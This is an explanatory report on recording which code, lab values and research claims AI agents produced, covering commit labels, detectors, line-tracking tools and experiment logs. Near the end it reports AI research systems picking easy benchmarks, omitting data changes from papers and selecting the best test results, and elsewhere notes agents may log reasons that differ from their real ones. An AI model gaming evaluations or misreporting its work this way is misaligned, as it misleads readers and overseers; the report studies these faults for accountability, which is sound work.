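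An exact match with a bot account was correct in every case the researchers checked by hand. A co-author line is weaker evidence of who did the work, because a person may have written most of the commit. The researchers had to separate such commits from those the agent wrote entirely. A configuration file shows only that someone set up the tool. Of the projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had commits that named Claude.

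Some agents are nearly invisible in commits because of how their work enters a project. Many agents submit a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a set of commits into the main code. The maintainer can then "squash" the set into one new commit, which may remove the agent's name. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census of commits with a separate collection of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in that collection but only 843 commits in the census, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. The two datasets cover somewhat different periods, but that cannot explain so large a reversal.

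Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, saw the same pattern in GitHub searches, which returned about 300 commits with Codex's email address but 2.1 million matches for branches (parallel lines of development) whose names began with "codex/". They also warn that tools change their traces so often that any list of these traces soon goes out of date, and they started a public list that other researchers can update. Older assistants, which complete a line as the programmer types, leave no searchable traces.

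The kind of trace researchers study can change what an agent appears to do. The agent Devin both opens pull requests and commits directly, so Khosravani and Mockus could compare the two kinds of trace for the same tool. Among the pull requests they could classify by type, 45% added features and 27% fixed bugs. Among the commits, the shares were 21% and 46%, so Devin would look like a maintenance tool to someone who studied only those.

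### Detecting commits that have no label

Labels can disappear because users or companies change a tool's settings. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text and that Cursor, an AI code editor, lets them turn its trailer off. Microsoft changed the default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases of its code editor, Visual Studio Code. The number of labelled commits may therefore fall only because a company changed a setting.

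The group's October 2026 study tested whether software could recognise an agent's commits without the label. The researchers collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and used signatures to identify the work of five agents. They then removed the signatures, trained detectors to tell agent commits from human ones, and tested each detector only on repositories it had not seen.

The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one; guessing would give 0.5. Agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, so even a modest error rate on human commits produces many false alarms. At the threshold the researchers used, the detector caught about half of all agent commits, and its precision was 0.332, meaning that about one in three flagged commits came from an agent. In a set of 100,000 commits,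 5,900 of them by agents, it would flag roughly 8,800, of which about 2,900 would be agent commits and 5,900 would be human work.

The detectors' true precision may be somewhat better. Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if they found no AI signature, so some of the apparent false alarms may be agent commits whose labels someone had removed. The detectors' score on labelled agent commits does not measure how often this happened.

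Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When the researchers compared commits of similar size and message length, the AUC of a detector based on features such as length, formatting and coding style fell from 0.786 to 0.543 for Claude Code, barely better than guessing. A developer who asks the agent for short messages would probably evade the detector.

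The detectors also performed poorly on agents absent from their training data. A vocabulary-based detector trained only on the other four agents scored 0.524 on Claude Code. Another problem was that performance declined over time. One detector's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's commits contained a standard template. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help maintainers decide which commits to review first but cannot replace attribution recorded at the time.

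In one reported dispute, the maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits had an agent's signature. The contributor replied that he had used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but without a record of AI use, nothing in the commits could show who was right.

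### A project in which agents wrote all the code

An auditor who relies on labels has to treat an unlabelled commit as human work. That would be wrong for any of the code in the project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Over 63 days, AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agents formalised the analysis of a test on which the proof of MIP\* = RE depends. That result establishes that a referee who questions two provers sharing quantum entanglement can verify a "yes" answer to any problem for which a computer could eventually confirm one, however long the computer takes.

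Commits in such a project may not have labels. Many agents commit under a developer's Git identity, so only an extra line in the commit message would show that they contributed. Lu and colleagues say that work on a long proof may pass between different models, supporting software and people, and each combination may label its commits differently or not at all.

Complete labels would have shown that agents wrote the code, but not what the people did. Human supervisors set the goals, decided what to do when the formal proof and the published paper disagreed, and checked that the final theorem meant what it should. The last task mattered because Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. An early version of one lemma, a smaller result used to prove the theorem, passed Lean's check but was useless for the next step because it allowed a trivial solution in an unrelated space. The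 project's review comments and notes on gaps in the proof record how such errors were found and repaired.

### Tracing security flaws back to AI tools

Incomplete labels can still help investigators, as a project at Georgia Tech demonstrates. The Vibe Security Radar looks for publicly reported security flaws that AI coding tools introduced. ("Vibe coding" means letting a model write software with little human checking.) It works backwards from the report:

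1. It collects advisories, the public notices of security flaws, from several databases.
2. It finds the commit that fixed each flaw, usually through a link in the advisory.
3. It runs `git blame`, a command that lists the last commit to change each line, on the code that the fix replaced. This points to the commit that may have introduced the flaw.
4. It searches that commit for signs of AI use, such as a co-author trailer or a bot's email address.
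5. A language model studies the fix to understand the flaw, and then judges whether the AI-labelled commit actually caused it.

The last step is necessary because `git blame` can point to the wrong commit. For example, if someone only re-indents a faulty line, the command may return their commit instead of the one that introduced the mistake. The project uses a small, cheap model for this judgement and acknowledges that it may misclassify borderline cases.

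By March 2026 the Radar had confirmed 74 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. It counted six new cases in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimates that the true total across open-source software is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700. He bases this partly on projects such as OpenClaw, which has had more than 300 security advisories. His team knows that OpenClaw relies heavily on AI-written code, but the Radar can confirm only about 20 cases there because its developers have removed most of the traces. The estimate is an informed guess, since nobody has established what share of the other advisories came from AI-written code.

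Claude Code appears in more of the confirmed cases than any other tool. Zhao attributes this mostly to the fact that it usually signs its commits, whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Claude Code is also very widely used. Suppose two tools each make 100,000 commits and introduce 100 flaws. If the first signs 90% of its commits and the second 5%, the Radar will find about 90 flaws from the first and five from the second, although their code is equally safe.

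A fairer comparison would divide the flaws in each tool's signed commits by the number of those commits. In this example, both tools then have one flaw per 1,000 commits. The method works only if developers are equally likely to leave the signature on good and bad code, but whole projects, such as OpenClaw, may remove it. It also requires labels that name the tool. A kernel commit marked "Assisted-by: LLM" could count towards the total for AI but not towards the rate for any particular model, which was Corbet's second reason for naming models.

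A count of flaws in AI-written code also does not show that the code is worse than what people write. Khosravani and Mockus looked at files in which a person later fixed a bug and checked who had made the commit just before the fix. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. This comparison may make the agents look better than they are, because people have had less time to find the bugs in recent commits and because unlabeled AI commits count as human.

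The Radar gives companies that make coding tools an incentive to stop labelling commits, since that is the easiest way to improve their numbers. Zhao's team hopes to get around missing labels with models that recognise AI-written code by its style. The results of Horikawa and colleagues suggest that such models could help the team choose which commits to investigate, but would be too unreliable for attributing a flaw to a particular tool.

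## Line-by-line attribution and saved agent sessions in code repositories

Some tools record an author for every line, which a commit trailer cannot do, while others save the agent's session and link it to the commit. Programmers often tidy up their history by replacing old commits with new ones, which is a problem for both kinds of tool because a record attached to an old commit does not automatically move to its replacement.

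### A common format for line records

In January 2026 the company behind the code editor Cursor published a draft standard for recording who wrote which lines. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines a *trace record*, a small structured file with these main fields:

| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| File path | The file's location in the repository | Yes |
| Line range | The first and last line of a block | Yes |
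| Contributor type | Human, AI, mixed or unknown | No |
| Model | The provider and exact model name | No |
| Conversation link | A web address for the session that produced the lines | No |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the lines in the range | No |
| Commit | The version of the code to which the line numbers refer | No |

"Mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. Because a record can include the model's name, it would allow the two searches that Linux developers gave up when they shortened their tag.

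To look up a line, a tool runs `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, then opens the trace for that commit and finds the range that contains the line. It has to use the line's number in that commit, since later insertions push lines down the file. The content hash helps when someone moves a block, because the hash stays the same. But one hash covers the whole range, so changing a single character in a block of 16 lines breaks the match.

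Cursor leaves the hardest parts to the developers who implement the format. They may store the records in local files, a database or anywhere else, and they must decide how to handle commits that are replaced. If an agent writes a script that generates code, the generated code should count as the agent's, but each tool must find its own way to detect it. The standard explicitly excludes legal ownership, the influence of training data and code quality, and it does not prescribe a user interface.

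*Agent Trace* (2026), a post by Cognition, the company that makes Devin, lists Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode as supporters of the format at its launch. In April the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) saw "early signals of adoption" in Cline, OpenCode and Git AI, and advised teams to assess tools that use the format. Public support is weaker evidence of adoption than working software that exchanges records. In late November the standard was still version 0.1.0, a request for comments. Its sample records would fail its own validation rule, which accepts two-part version numbers, such as 1.0, but not three-part ones. One developer, in a note also called *Agent Trace* (2026), complained that the specification did not explain where or how anyone would use the records. He was already telling his agent to attach a transcript to each pull request.

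### How Git AI follows a line

Git AI, a free extension to Git, supplies much of what the standard leaves open. Git AI began as a weekend project, when its founder wanted to know how much of his code came from AI. Cursor and Claude Code counted the lines they had inserted, but their totals were nowhere near the number that GitHub showed he had added over the same period. Agents' lines often disappear before anyone commits them, so a useful count has to follow each line from the edit to the commit and beyond. The procedure has five steps:

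1. Before an agent edits a file, it triggers a hook, which here means a script that the agent runs at a set point. The hook saves a checkpoint and credits any change since the previous checkpoint to the human developer.
2. After the edit, a second hook saves another checkpoint. Git AI credits the difference between the two to the agent and records the model and the session.
3. When the developer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list of line ranges for each session. It attaches the list to the commit as a *Git note*, a piece of text that Git stores separately from the commit it describes.
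4. If the developer later squashes the commit, or *rebases* it (re-creates it on top of a newer version of the code), the new commit has a new hash and no note. Git AI compares the old and new code and writes a new note, usually within a tenth of a second.
5. When someone asks who wrote a file, Git AI runs `git blame`, looks up the note for each commit that appears, and checks each line's original number against the ranges.

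Git AI relies on agents to mark the code they write and does not try to detect AI code from its style. Its records are therefore much stronger evidence than the output of the detectors that Horikawa and colleagues tested. The fourth step still requires some inference, because a developer resolving a conflict during a rebase may reorder or rewrite the agent's lines, and the software then has to match the new text to the old.

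It also has to detect that history has changed. According to Git AI, attribution does not follow a file renamed with `git mv`, and the tool does not track programs that rewrite a repository's history in bulk. Merges made with the button on GitHub or GitLab are a more common problem. They happen on the platform's server, so the copy of Git AI on the developer's laptop cannot repair the note. A project needs either Git AI's team version or an automated job to repair it.

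Because a note is stored separately from its commit, someone can change it later without changing the commit's hash, whereas editing a trailer changes the hash.

### Edits that the hooks miss

The first two steps work only if the hook recognises the agent's action as an edit. Git AI's *Changelog* describes three cases in which it did not. GitHub's command-line Copilot renamed its editing tools, the desktop version of Codex added a prefix to its tool names, and Cursor introduced a new editing tool. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI released an update. The company gives no estimate of how many edits the hook missed.

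Agent edits that the software misses are probably credited to the developer, because under the procedure above, the next checkpoint before an agent's edit assigns every unexplained change to the developer. An earlier bug also credited people with some lines that lay between an agent's edits. "Unknown" would be a more accurate label, but the software cannot apply it to a gap it has not detected. The same thing should happen when a developer pastes in code from a chatbot in a web browser, since no coding agent runs a hook. An auditor can therefore trust a label that credits an agent more than one that credits a person.

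Git AI has also fixed a series of faults in rebuilding notes, which had been lost or attached to the wrong commits after some squash merges, rebases and pull requests from copies of a repository. In repositories that receive about 1,000 commits an hour, developers' uploads of notes conflicted and some failed, so the company now offers a separate server for very large projects. It also tests new versions before release by running random sequences of rebases, squashes and similar operations. These measures help less with old code. For a commit made while one of the faults existed, an auditor would need to know which versions of Git AI and the agent the developer was using.

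The maintenance is ongoing because every agent's maker can change its tools at any time. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders, and Git AI now describes itself as part of OpenAI. A company that sells its own coding agent is therefore responsible for keeping track of its competitors' agents.

### The case for linking whole commits

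Entire, a rival tool, saves the complete session and links it to a commit instead of trying to maintain an author for every line. Entire's *Checkpoints* explains that when a developer commits, the software stores the session log in the repository but apart from the code, and adds a trailer such as "Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7" to the commit message. Entire calls the saved session a checkpoint, a term Git AI uses for the record of a single step of editing. The trailer contains only an identifier, which leads to the prompts, the agent's replies and a list of the files the agent touched.

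Entire gives two sets of reasons for this design. First, an ordinary push does not upload Git notes, hosting platforms support them inconsistently, and each note is attached to a commit hash that changes whenever someone rewrites the commit. A trailer is part of the commit message, so it normally moves to the new commit with the rest of the message. Second, lines of code shift, split, merge with neighbouring edits and get rewritten, so keeping an author attached to each one would require repair software to run everywhere that history can change.

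Entire's `entire blame` command tags each line as AI, mixed or human, but the tag describes the whole commit that introduced the line. A line that a person edited by hand in an AI commit is therefore still tagged as AI. The human tag means only that Entire has no AI data for the commit, so it has the same weakness as a human label from Git AI.

Git AI addresses some of the objections to notes by uploading them itself and rebuilding them after most changes. Entire's argument about repair is stronger, and Git AI's long list of fixes supports it. But the trailer can also be lost when commits are rewritten. Entire's *Troubleshooting* warns that some platforms remove trailers during a squash merge, and that GitLab does so unless the project changes its message template. The session still exists, but the new commit has no link to it.

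A broken trailer is easier to repair than a lost note, because someone who finds the right session can restore the link with one line of text, while replacing the note requires software to work out the authorship of every line of code again. Entire also has a command for manually attaching a session to the latest commit when the hooks did not run or the work began in another folder. The transcript is still a captured record, but the link then depends on someone's later judgement that the session produced the code.

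An ordinary `git clone` copies branches and tags, but not notes or the separate references where recent versions of Entire store sessions by default. An auditor who clones the project will see Entire's trailers but must fetch the sessions and any Git AI notes separately.

### Ten lines after a squash

Suppose Ana asks an agent to make a program retry failed uploads. The agent writes lines 41 to 50 of `upload.py`. Ana sees that the program would retry forever, so she rewrites lines 44 to 46 in her editor to set a limit, and commits the result. In a second commit she adds lines 51 to 55, which she wrote herself. Tom reviews both commits, approves the pull request and squashes the commits into one. Ana uses Git AI and Entire, and her agent adds a co-author trailer.

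If everything works, Git AI's note on the new commit has an entry like this:

```
upload.py
  session_1 41-43,47-50
```

The three kinds of record then give these answers:

| Record | Who wrote this line? | Why was it written? | Who approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author trailer | An agent helped with the commit, but all 15 lines look alike. | No answer | No answer |
| Line-level note | The agent wrote seven lines and Ana wrote eight. | No answer, except through its link to the session | No answer |
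| Session log | The agent first wrote ten lines. The log does not show who changed three of them. | Ana asked for failed uploads to be retried. | No answer |

Of the three records, only the note answers the first question for every line. An investigator with only the session log could compare the agent's ten lines with the committed file and see that three had changed, but would have to guess who changed them. None of these records contains Ana's reason for the limit, because she made the change outside the session. If a later fault involves that limit, the investigator will have to look for her reason in the commit message or review comments, and she may not have given it there.

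Even a correct note records only who made the edit. If Ana had dictated the seven lines word for word, Git AI would still attribute them to the agent. The session log would show the dictation, much as the transcripts that Luthra and colleagues kept showed who had made the decisions in their X-ray experiments.

The hosting platform records Tom's approval in the pull request's history. His approval applies to the version he reviewed, and the squash created a new commit, so an auditor should check that the code is the same. Git computes a hash for the complete set of files in a commit, separate from the commit's own hash. If nobody changed the main branch in the meantime, the hash for the files should be identical before and after the squash. Git AI's note may name Ana as the person who ran the session, but that does not show who approved the result.

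Now suppose that Tom squashed the commits with GitLab's merge button, and that the project had neither changed the message template nor set up Git AI's server-side repair. The new commit would have no note and no trailers, so Entire would tag all 15 lines as human, although the agent wrote seven of them. An investigator might still find Ana's request in the session log by searching for sessions that touched `upload.py` around the right date, but someone who saw only the human tags would have no reason to search.

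### What saved sessions expose

Of these records, session logs provide the most information about why code exists, but they are also the riskiest to keep. Developers paste error messages, database addresses and customer records into prompts, and agents read files that may contain passwords. By default, Entire stores the logs in the project's own repository and uploads them whenever the developer pushes code. Anyone who can read the repository can also read the logs, and Entire warns that they are public if the repository is public.

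The company removes what it can before storing a session. Entire's *Security & Privacy* lists nine layers of redaction, most of which look for passwords, access keys and similar secrets. One looks for several hundred known formats, and another for settings whose names suggest a password, such as `DB_PASSWORD`. The first layer removes any run of ten or more letters and digits whose Shannon entropy exceeds 4.5. This quantity measures how varied the characters are:

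*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the string that is character *i*. The entropy of a string of *n* characters is highest when all its characters differ, when it equals log₂ *n*. Since log₂ 22 is about 4.46 and log₂ 23 about 4.52, a string needs at least 23 characters to cross the threshold, assuming that Entire measures entropy in the usual way. The rule suits long random keys, and it does not flag commit hashes, which use only 16 different characters and so cannot exceed 4 bits. But it cannot catch a ten-character password. If Ana typed "the test server's password is Bluebird77" into a prompt, the other layers would probably miss the password too, because it matches no known format and is not a named setting. Entire acknowledges that short passwords can get through.

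Personal data has less protection. The layer that removes email addresses and phone numbers is off unless a project turns it on, and even then it doesn't remove street addresses by default. Entire can also run an OpenAI model to look for names and other personal details, but only in repositories that store sessions the older way, in a single branch, which is no longer the default. No layer examines images, so a screenshot of a customer's account reaches the server intact.

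Some copies never go through redaction at all:

| What is stored | Where | Redaction | Does it leave the developer's machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and transcripts | The repository, apart from the code | Detected secrets; personal data only if switched on | Yes, with the next push |
| Images from the session | With the transcript | None | Yes, with the next push |
| Snapshots of the source code during a session | Temporary "shadow" branches | None, though they omit files that Git ignores | No, unless someone pushes them by hand |
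| The agent's original session files | The agent's own folder | None | Entire does not upload them |

A project can limit the exposure by keeping sessions on developers' machines or sending them to a separate private repository. Both choices make the record less dependable for anyone else. If Entire cannot reach the private repository, it shows a warning but still allows the code push, so a published commit can have a trailer that points to a session stored only on Ana's laptop.

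Git AI keeps sessions outside Git, on the developer's machine, in Git AI's cloud or on a server that the customer runs. In the team version, only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript. Ana's manager therefore can't read hers, but an auditor may need her cooperation to see it. Agent Trace likewise stores a link instead of the conversation. Cognition welcomes this because it helps to keep personal data out of the trace records. But an auditor can follow the link only while the company hosting the conversation keeps it and grants access. If the company deletes the conversation, the trace record will still attribute lines 41 to 43 to a model, but Ana's request will be gone.

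## Laboratory notebooks and experiment logs written by people and AI agents

A laboratory result begins with a physical sample, unlike a program, which a code repository can hold in full. A laboratory notebook therefore has to show which material scientists used, as well as what they did, when, and who did it. In paper notebooks, they rely on handwriting, dates and signatures to show who did the work and when. Many laboratories now use electronic notebooks, which are databases where scientists enter results and attach instrument files to sample records.

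An AI agent can read an instrument, fit a curve to the data and write the notebook entry within seconds. If it works through a scientist's account, the name on the entry doesn't identify who made it. An agent may also choose what to measure next or which of several fits to keep. A scientist who made those choices could at least try to explain them afterwards.

### Numbers without files

*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) describes APS ELN, a notebook that people and language-model agents share in one materials laboratory. Penkov founded and owns the company that develops the notebook. The paper nevertheless openly describes the notebook's faults, and Penkov and Shen have published a pseudonymised copy of the audit trail and the scripts they used for their counts.

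Between March and October 2026, the audit trail logged 7,710 writes, of which language models made 2,043 (26%). During a working session, the models typically made one write every second or two, while the busiest human users averaged one every 9 to 23 seconds. The trail records the time, account and operation, and marks anything that arrived through the agents' interface. Without that mark, nobody could distinguish Penkov's own entries from those a language model made under his account. An experimental agent and a program that wrote up its session logs shared another account, so the account name does not distinguish them either. The trail also does not keep the original number when someone overwrites it, although regulated drug manufacturers must keep the original.

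Penkov and Shen traced eight studies from the sample to the stored numbers. In the six that people had written up, the notebook usually showed which files belonged to which sample, but never which file a number came from. Of the 26 numbers, 13 matched what software extracted from an attached file, four differed, and nine had no counterpart in any file. People had typed in the numbers by hand, including those that matched.

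Some of the errors were obvious, such as a coating 319.4 metres thick, but others were not. One entry gave a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the attached file gave 8.97. The notebook did not store software versions, and 62% of its files had no hash, so no one could tell from the database whether someone had changed the file, updated the software or averaged a different set of indentations. In another study, two curve fits were recorded under the same X-ray measurement. One had a different specimen's code in its title, and nothing indicated which fit the laboratory had accepted.

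In the two studies written up by software, the entries named the source file and the accepted fit for every reported number, and spot checks found no mismatches. But the entries recorded all of this in free text. One study had 397 attached files and no entries in the table of values, so a program searching that table would have found nothing.

### A source for every value

Penkov and Shen then rebuilt the database so that each number has its own source record, which they call value-level provenance:

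| Source of the value | What the notebook stores with it |
|---|---|
| Reader | The file, the program that extracted the number, that program's version, and the name of the quantity |
| Derived | The formula, its version and the input values |
| Manual | That a person typed or edited the value, with a note of any program that originally extracted it |
| Unknown | That whoever wrote the value gave no source |

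A "drift check" extracts every Reader value again from the stored file and flags any that have changed. Some values depend on what the researcher selects. To measure the height of a coating's edge, for example, a researcher compares two rectangles on a map of the surface, and in one study different rectangles gave heights from 230 to 770 nanometres. The notebook therefore stores the rectangles' coordinates with the value, and the check reuses them.

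For derived values, the check repeats the calculation. One study computed how fast a coating wears as

*K* = *A* / (2*FN*)

where *A* is the cross-section of the worn track, *F* the load and *N* the number of back-and-forth cycles. Three measurements of *A* averaged 0.00598 mm². With a load of 9.81 newtons and 1,000 cycles, *K* is 3.05 × 10⁻⁷ mm³ per newton-millimetre. If someone later corrects one of the three areas, the check flags the wear rate as out of date.

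Agents recorded two new studies to test the design, one using X-ray reflectivity and one measuring friction and wear. They attached eight files and stored 22 values in the X-ray study, and 11 files and 24 values in the other. All 46 values passed the drift check. A separate script, which did not use the notebook's extraction programs, closely reproduced 44 of them. The other two differed, a friction coefficient by up to 4% and a step height by up to 10%, because the script used simpler rules to select the relevant data.

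This test was fairly easy because the agents had instructions to store only extracted or calculated values and worked in empty notebooks. Penkov and Shen have not yet measured how often the check raises a flag in months of ordinary use. A wrong value can also pass the check, since a program with a bug will extract the same wrong number every time.

Penkov and Shen examined five rival systems, none of which links an individual number to both the file it came from and the version of the program that extracted it. They relied on documentation and source code and didn't run the systems. An agent did the initial search, and Penkov checked the results. He has a stake in the outcome, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison.

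### Who proposed, decided and corrected

Even the rebuilt notebook has no field for recording which fit the laboratory accepted, or why. That information belongs in *decision-level provenance*, a record of who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each step, and on what evidence.

Luthra and colleagues reconstructed a record of their X-ray experiments from the transcripts. One scientist worked with a lead agent and four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew live plots. Over three experiments they exchanged 4,794 messages. The transcripts also contain the edits that agents made with their editing tools, including the old text, new text, time and author. Readers can therefore link an idea to the decision to adopt it, the code that implemented it and the result.

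In one case, the scientist noticed that a scattering pattern seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent agreed and passed the question to the analysis agent, whose first script missed the peak. The analysis agent then plotted the pattern beside neighbouring patterns, saw roughly where the peak was, and wrote a second script that located it. The team later used this peak to decide where to measure. Someone reading only the scripts and data would not learn that the search began with the scientist's remark.

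The reconstruction also covers ideas that the team did not adopt, which do not appear in the final code. Luthra and colleagues identified 1,596 ideas. The team adopted about two thirds of them, and the rest include ideas that someone declined or postponed.

The scientist's share of the work depends heavily on what one counts:

| Scientist's share of | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
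| All text | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| All messages | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Messages whose main purpose was to propose an idea | 72% | 58% | 58% |
| Individual ideas | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| Errors caught | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Decisions | 38% | 31% | 35% |
| Decisions on ideas that someone else had proposed | 55% | 51% | 51% |

The two rows about ideas differ because agents put many ideas into long messages that were mainly about something else. In the third experiment, the lead agent proposed 283 ideas but sent only 42 messages mainly to propose an idea. The scientist therefore looks like the main source of ideas by message count but almost irrelevant by word count. The last row is probably the most informative for accountability because it shows how often the scientist ruled on other participants' suggestions. The scientist's own ideas were also more likely than the agents' to end up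 in code.

The record also includes mistakes by the scientist that agents caught. The scientist once gave the agents the wrong data folder, and another time a value that was off by a factor of ten.

These percentages are approximate, especially those that depend on a message's purpose. Two people independently classified 60 messages, chosen to include many hard cases, and agreed on the main purpose of only 57%. All the numbers come from one scientist at one instrument. Outsiders can download only a sanitised excerpt of the audit record, and access to the rest is subject to the facility's security policy.

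### What workflow systems leave out

Scientists who run large computations already have software that records provenance automatically. AiiDA, a widely cited example, stores every calculation, its inputs and its outputs as a graph. *Novel fast Li-ion conductors for solid-state electrolytes from first-principles* (2026), a search for battery materials, used AiiDA for every calculation. In the graph for one candidate, Li₇NbO₆, one kind of link connects data to the workflow that produced them, and the other connects a workflow to the calculations it started. A reader can follow the links back from a result to the original inputs. *AiiDA 1.0, a scalable computational infrastructure for automated reproducible workflows* (2020) argues that software has to capture these links as the work happens, because reconstructing them afterwards has become intractable.

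Such a graph can show that task A's output went into task B, but *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) points out that it does not explain why the workflow took that path. This matters less in a fixed workflow, because anyone can read the code to find the rule that determined the path, whereas an agent may not have followed a written rule.

*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the W3C provenance model so that prompts, responses and decisions appear in the same graph as the computations. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an agent may still log a tidy reason that differs from what drove its choice, and the graph omits any step outside the recorded system, such as a manual edit. Records can also lack detail inside the system. The research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) logs each action its agent takes, but when the agent runs a script, the recorder can only compare the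 folder's contents before and after the run.

In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in records from a physical instrument when they analysed about 118,000 saved events from an atomic force microscope. In sessions that people seemed to be running, operators spent nearly a third of the measuring time remeasuring the same area with different settings. The files do not record what was wrong with the previous attempt. They also do not record whether a person or a program was in control, so Kalinin and colleagues had to infer this from how regular the timing was. They could match only about a fifth of the records to a material.

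Under one proposal, logs of AI-controlled experiments would record the goal, the evidence, the options considered, the uncertainty, the action chosen, any human override and the outcome. Scientists would explain only their consequential choices, such as why they picked a region or stopped an experiment, because they cannot describe every adjustment they make.

### Approval before the agent acts

Another approach is to record a person's permission first and check each of the agent's actions against it. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tried this at the University of Toronto with an instrument that separates a chemical mixture and identifies its components. The agent had to find out which of six oxidant systems produced the most of a certain dye, using 28 small wells on a plate. Before it could start, a researcher had to approve a card listing the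 objective, the wells, the method and the maximum number of injections into the instrument.

The main log contains 465 tool calls in order, with their inputs and results. Software rejected or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, including an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled it to act. Logging rejected requests lets an auditor see what the agent tried to do as well as what it did. The agent submitted 13 wells during the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted almost eight and a half hours. It found that potassium permanganate worked best by far, with the best wells of the next three oxidants giving only 7% to 8% as much product. Potassium permanganate also ranked first in a separate analysis in the manufacturer's software.

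About 20 minutes after approving the card, the human researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new limit went into the campaign record without a new approval. The campaign used only 20 injections, but an auditor comparing the card with the record would find two different limits and an approval for only the first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this as a design flaw.

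The log also does not cover the bench work, in which people prepared the plate by hand. Two wells gave no usable data. The agent suspected failed sample transfers, but there was no event log of them to check.

### A disputed film thickness

Suppose that a paper reports a carbon film 41.9 nanometres thick, and another group thinks it is closer to 38. The laboratory measured the film by X-ray reflectivity. X-rays bounce off the top and bottom of the film and interfere, so the reflected intensity rises and falls as the angle changes. For a single film, the thickness is roughly

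*d* ≈ 2π / Δ*q*

where Δ*q* is the spacing between neighbouring peaks, with the angle converted to a quantity called the scattering vector. A spacing of 0.150 nm⁻¹ gives 41.9 nanometres. In practice, software fits a model of the film's thickness, density and roughness to the whole curve, and more than one model may fit well. Here an agent produced two fits, and the notebook says that a scientist called Lena accepted one.

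An investigator would need the following entries. The last column shows how much of each the rebuilt APS ELN would hold:

| Entry | What it should contain | In APS ELN |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 41.9 nm, the fit file, and the program and version that extracted the number | Yes |
| Fit | The file, its hash, the film model and settings, and the agent that made it | The file, its hash and the account that uploaded it |
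| Link from fit to scan | The identifier and hash of the scan the agent used | At most, the scan's name inside the fit file |
| Raw scan | The original instrument file, its hash, the time and the operator | The file, its hash and the upload details |
| Specimen | Its code, its materials and the run that produced it | Yes, if someone entered them |
| Rejected fit | The other fit and the reason for rejecting it | The file, if someone attached it; a reason only in free text |
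| Acceptance | Who accepted which fit, when, why, and what they looked at | Only in free text |
| Corrections | The old and new values, who changed them and when | Everything except the old value |

The investigator first extracts the stored value from the fit file again and still gets 41.9, so nobody made a copying error. The raw scan matches its hash, so the file is the one the laboratory uploaded. But the scan's peaks are 0.165 nm⁻¹ apart, which gives about 38.1 nanometres. The most likely explanations are that the fit was poor or that the agent fitted a different scan. The fit file lists a scan from another specimen, so the agent fitted the wrong scan.

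Whether Lena should have caught the mistake depends on what the acceptance entry records. If it records that she compared the fitted curve with the scan from the correct specimen, she had the evidence and missed it. If she saw only the agent's summary, with a thickness and a good quality-of-fit score, she had little chance of noticing the mistake. If the audit trail shows that the acceptance was written through the agents' interface, her name on it is not evidence that she looked at the fit.

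## Linking each claim in a research report to its evidence

A notebook like Penkov and Shen's can link a number to the file it came from, but most readers see the number only in a paper that interprets it. AI systems can now run computer experiments and write the whole paper themselves. To check such a paper, a reader needs to know what evidence supports each claim and what the system tried but didn't report.

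### What logs add to the finished paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that do machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, deciding whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, so that the underlying models could not have met it in training. They then looked for four faults:

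| Fault | Meaning | What the two systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | Choosing easy test datasets | Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of runs. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see earlier best scores, and 18% when it could not. |
| Data leakage | Letting test data into training | Neither system did this, but both sometimes used part of the data, or invented new data, without mentioning it in the paper. |
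| Metric misuse | Reporting only the most flattering measure | There was no sign of deliberate misuse, but the choice could depend on which measure the instructions listed first. |
| Post-hoc selection | Running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test score | Both systems did this. |

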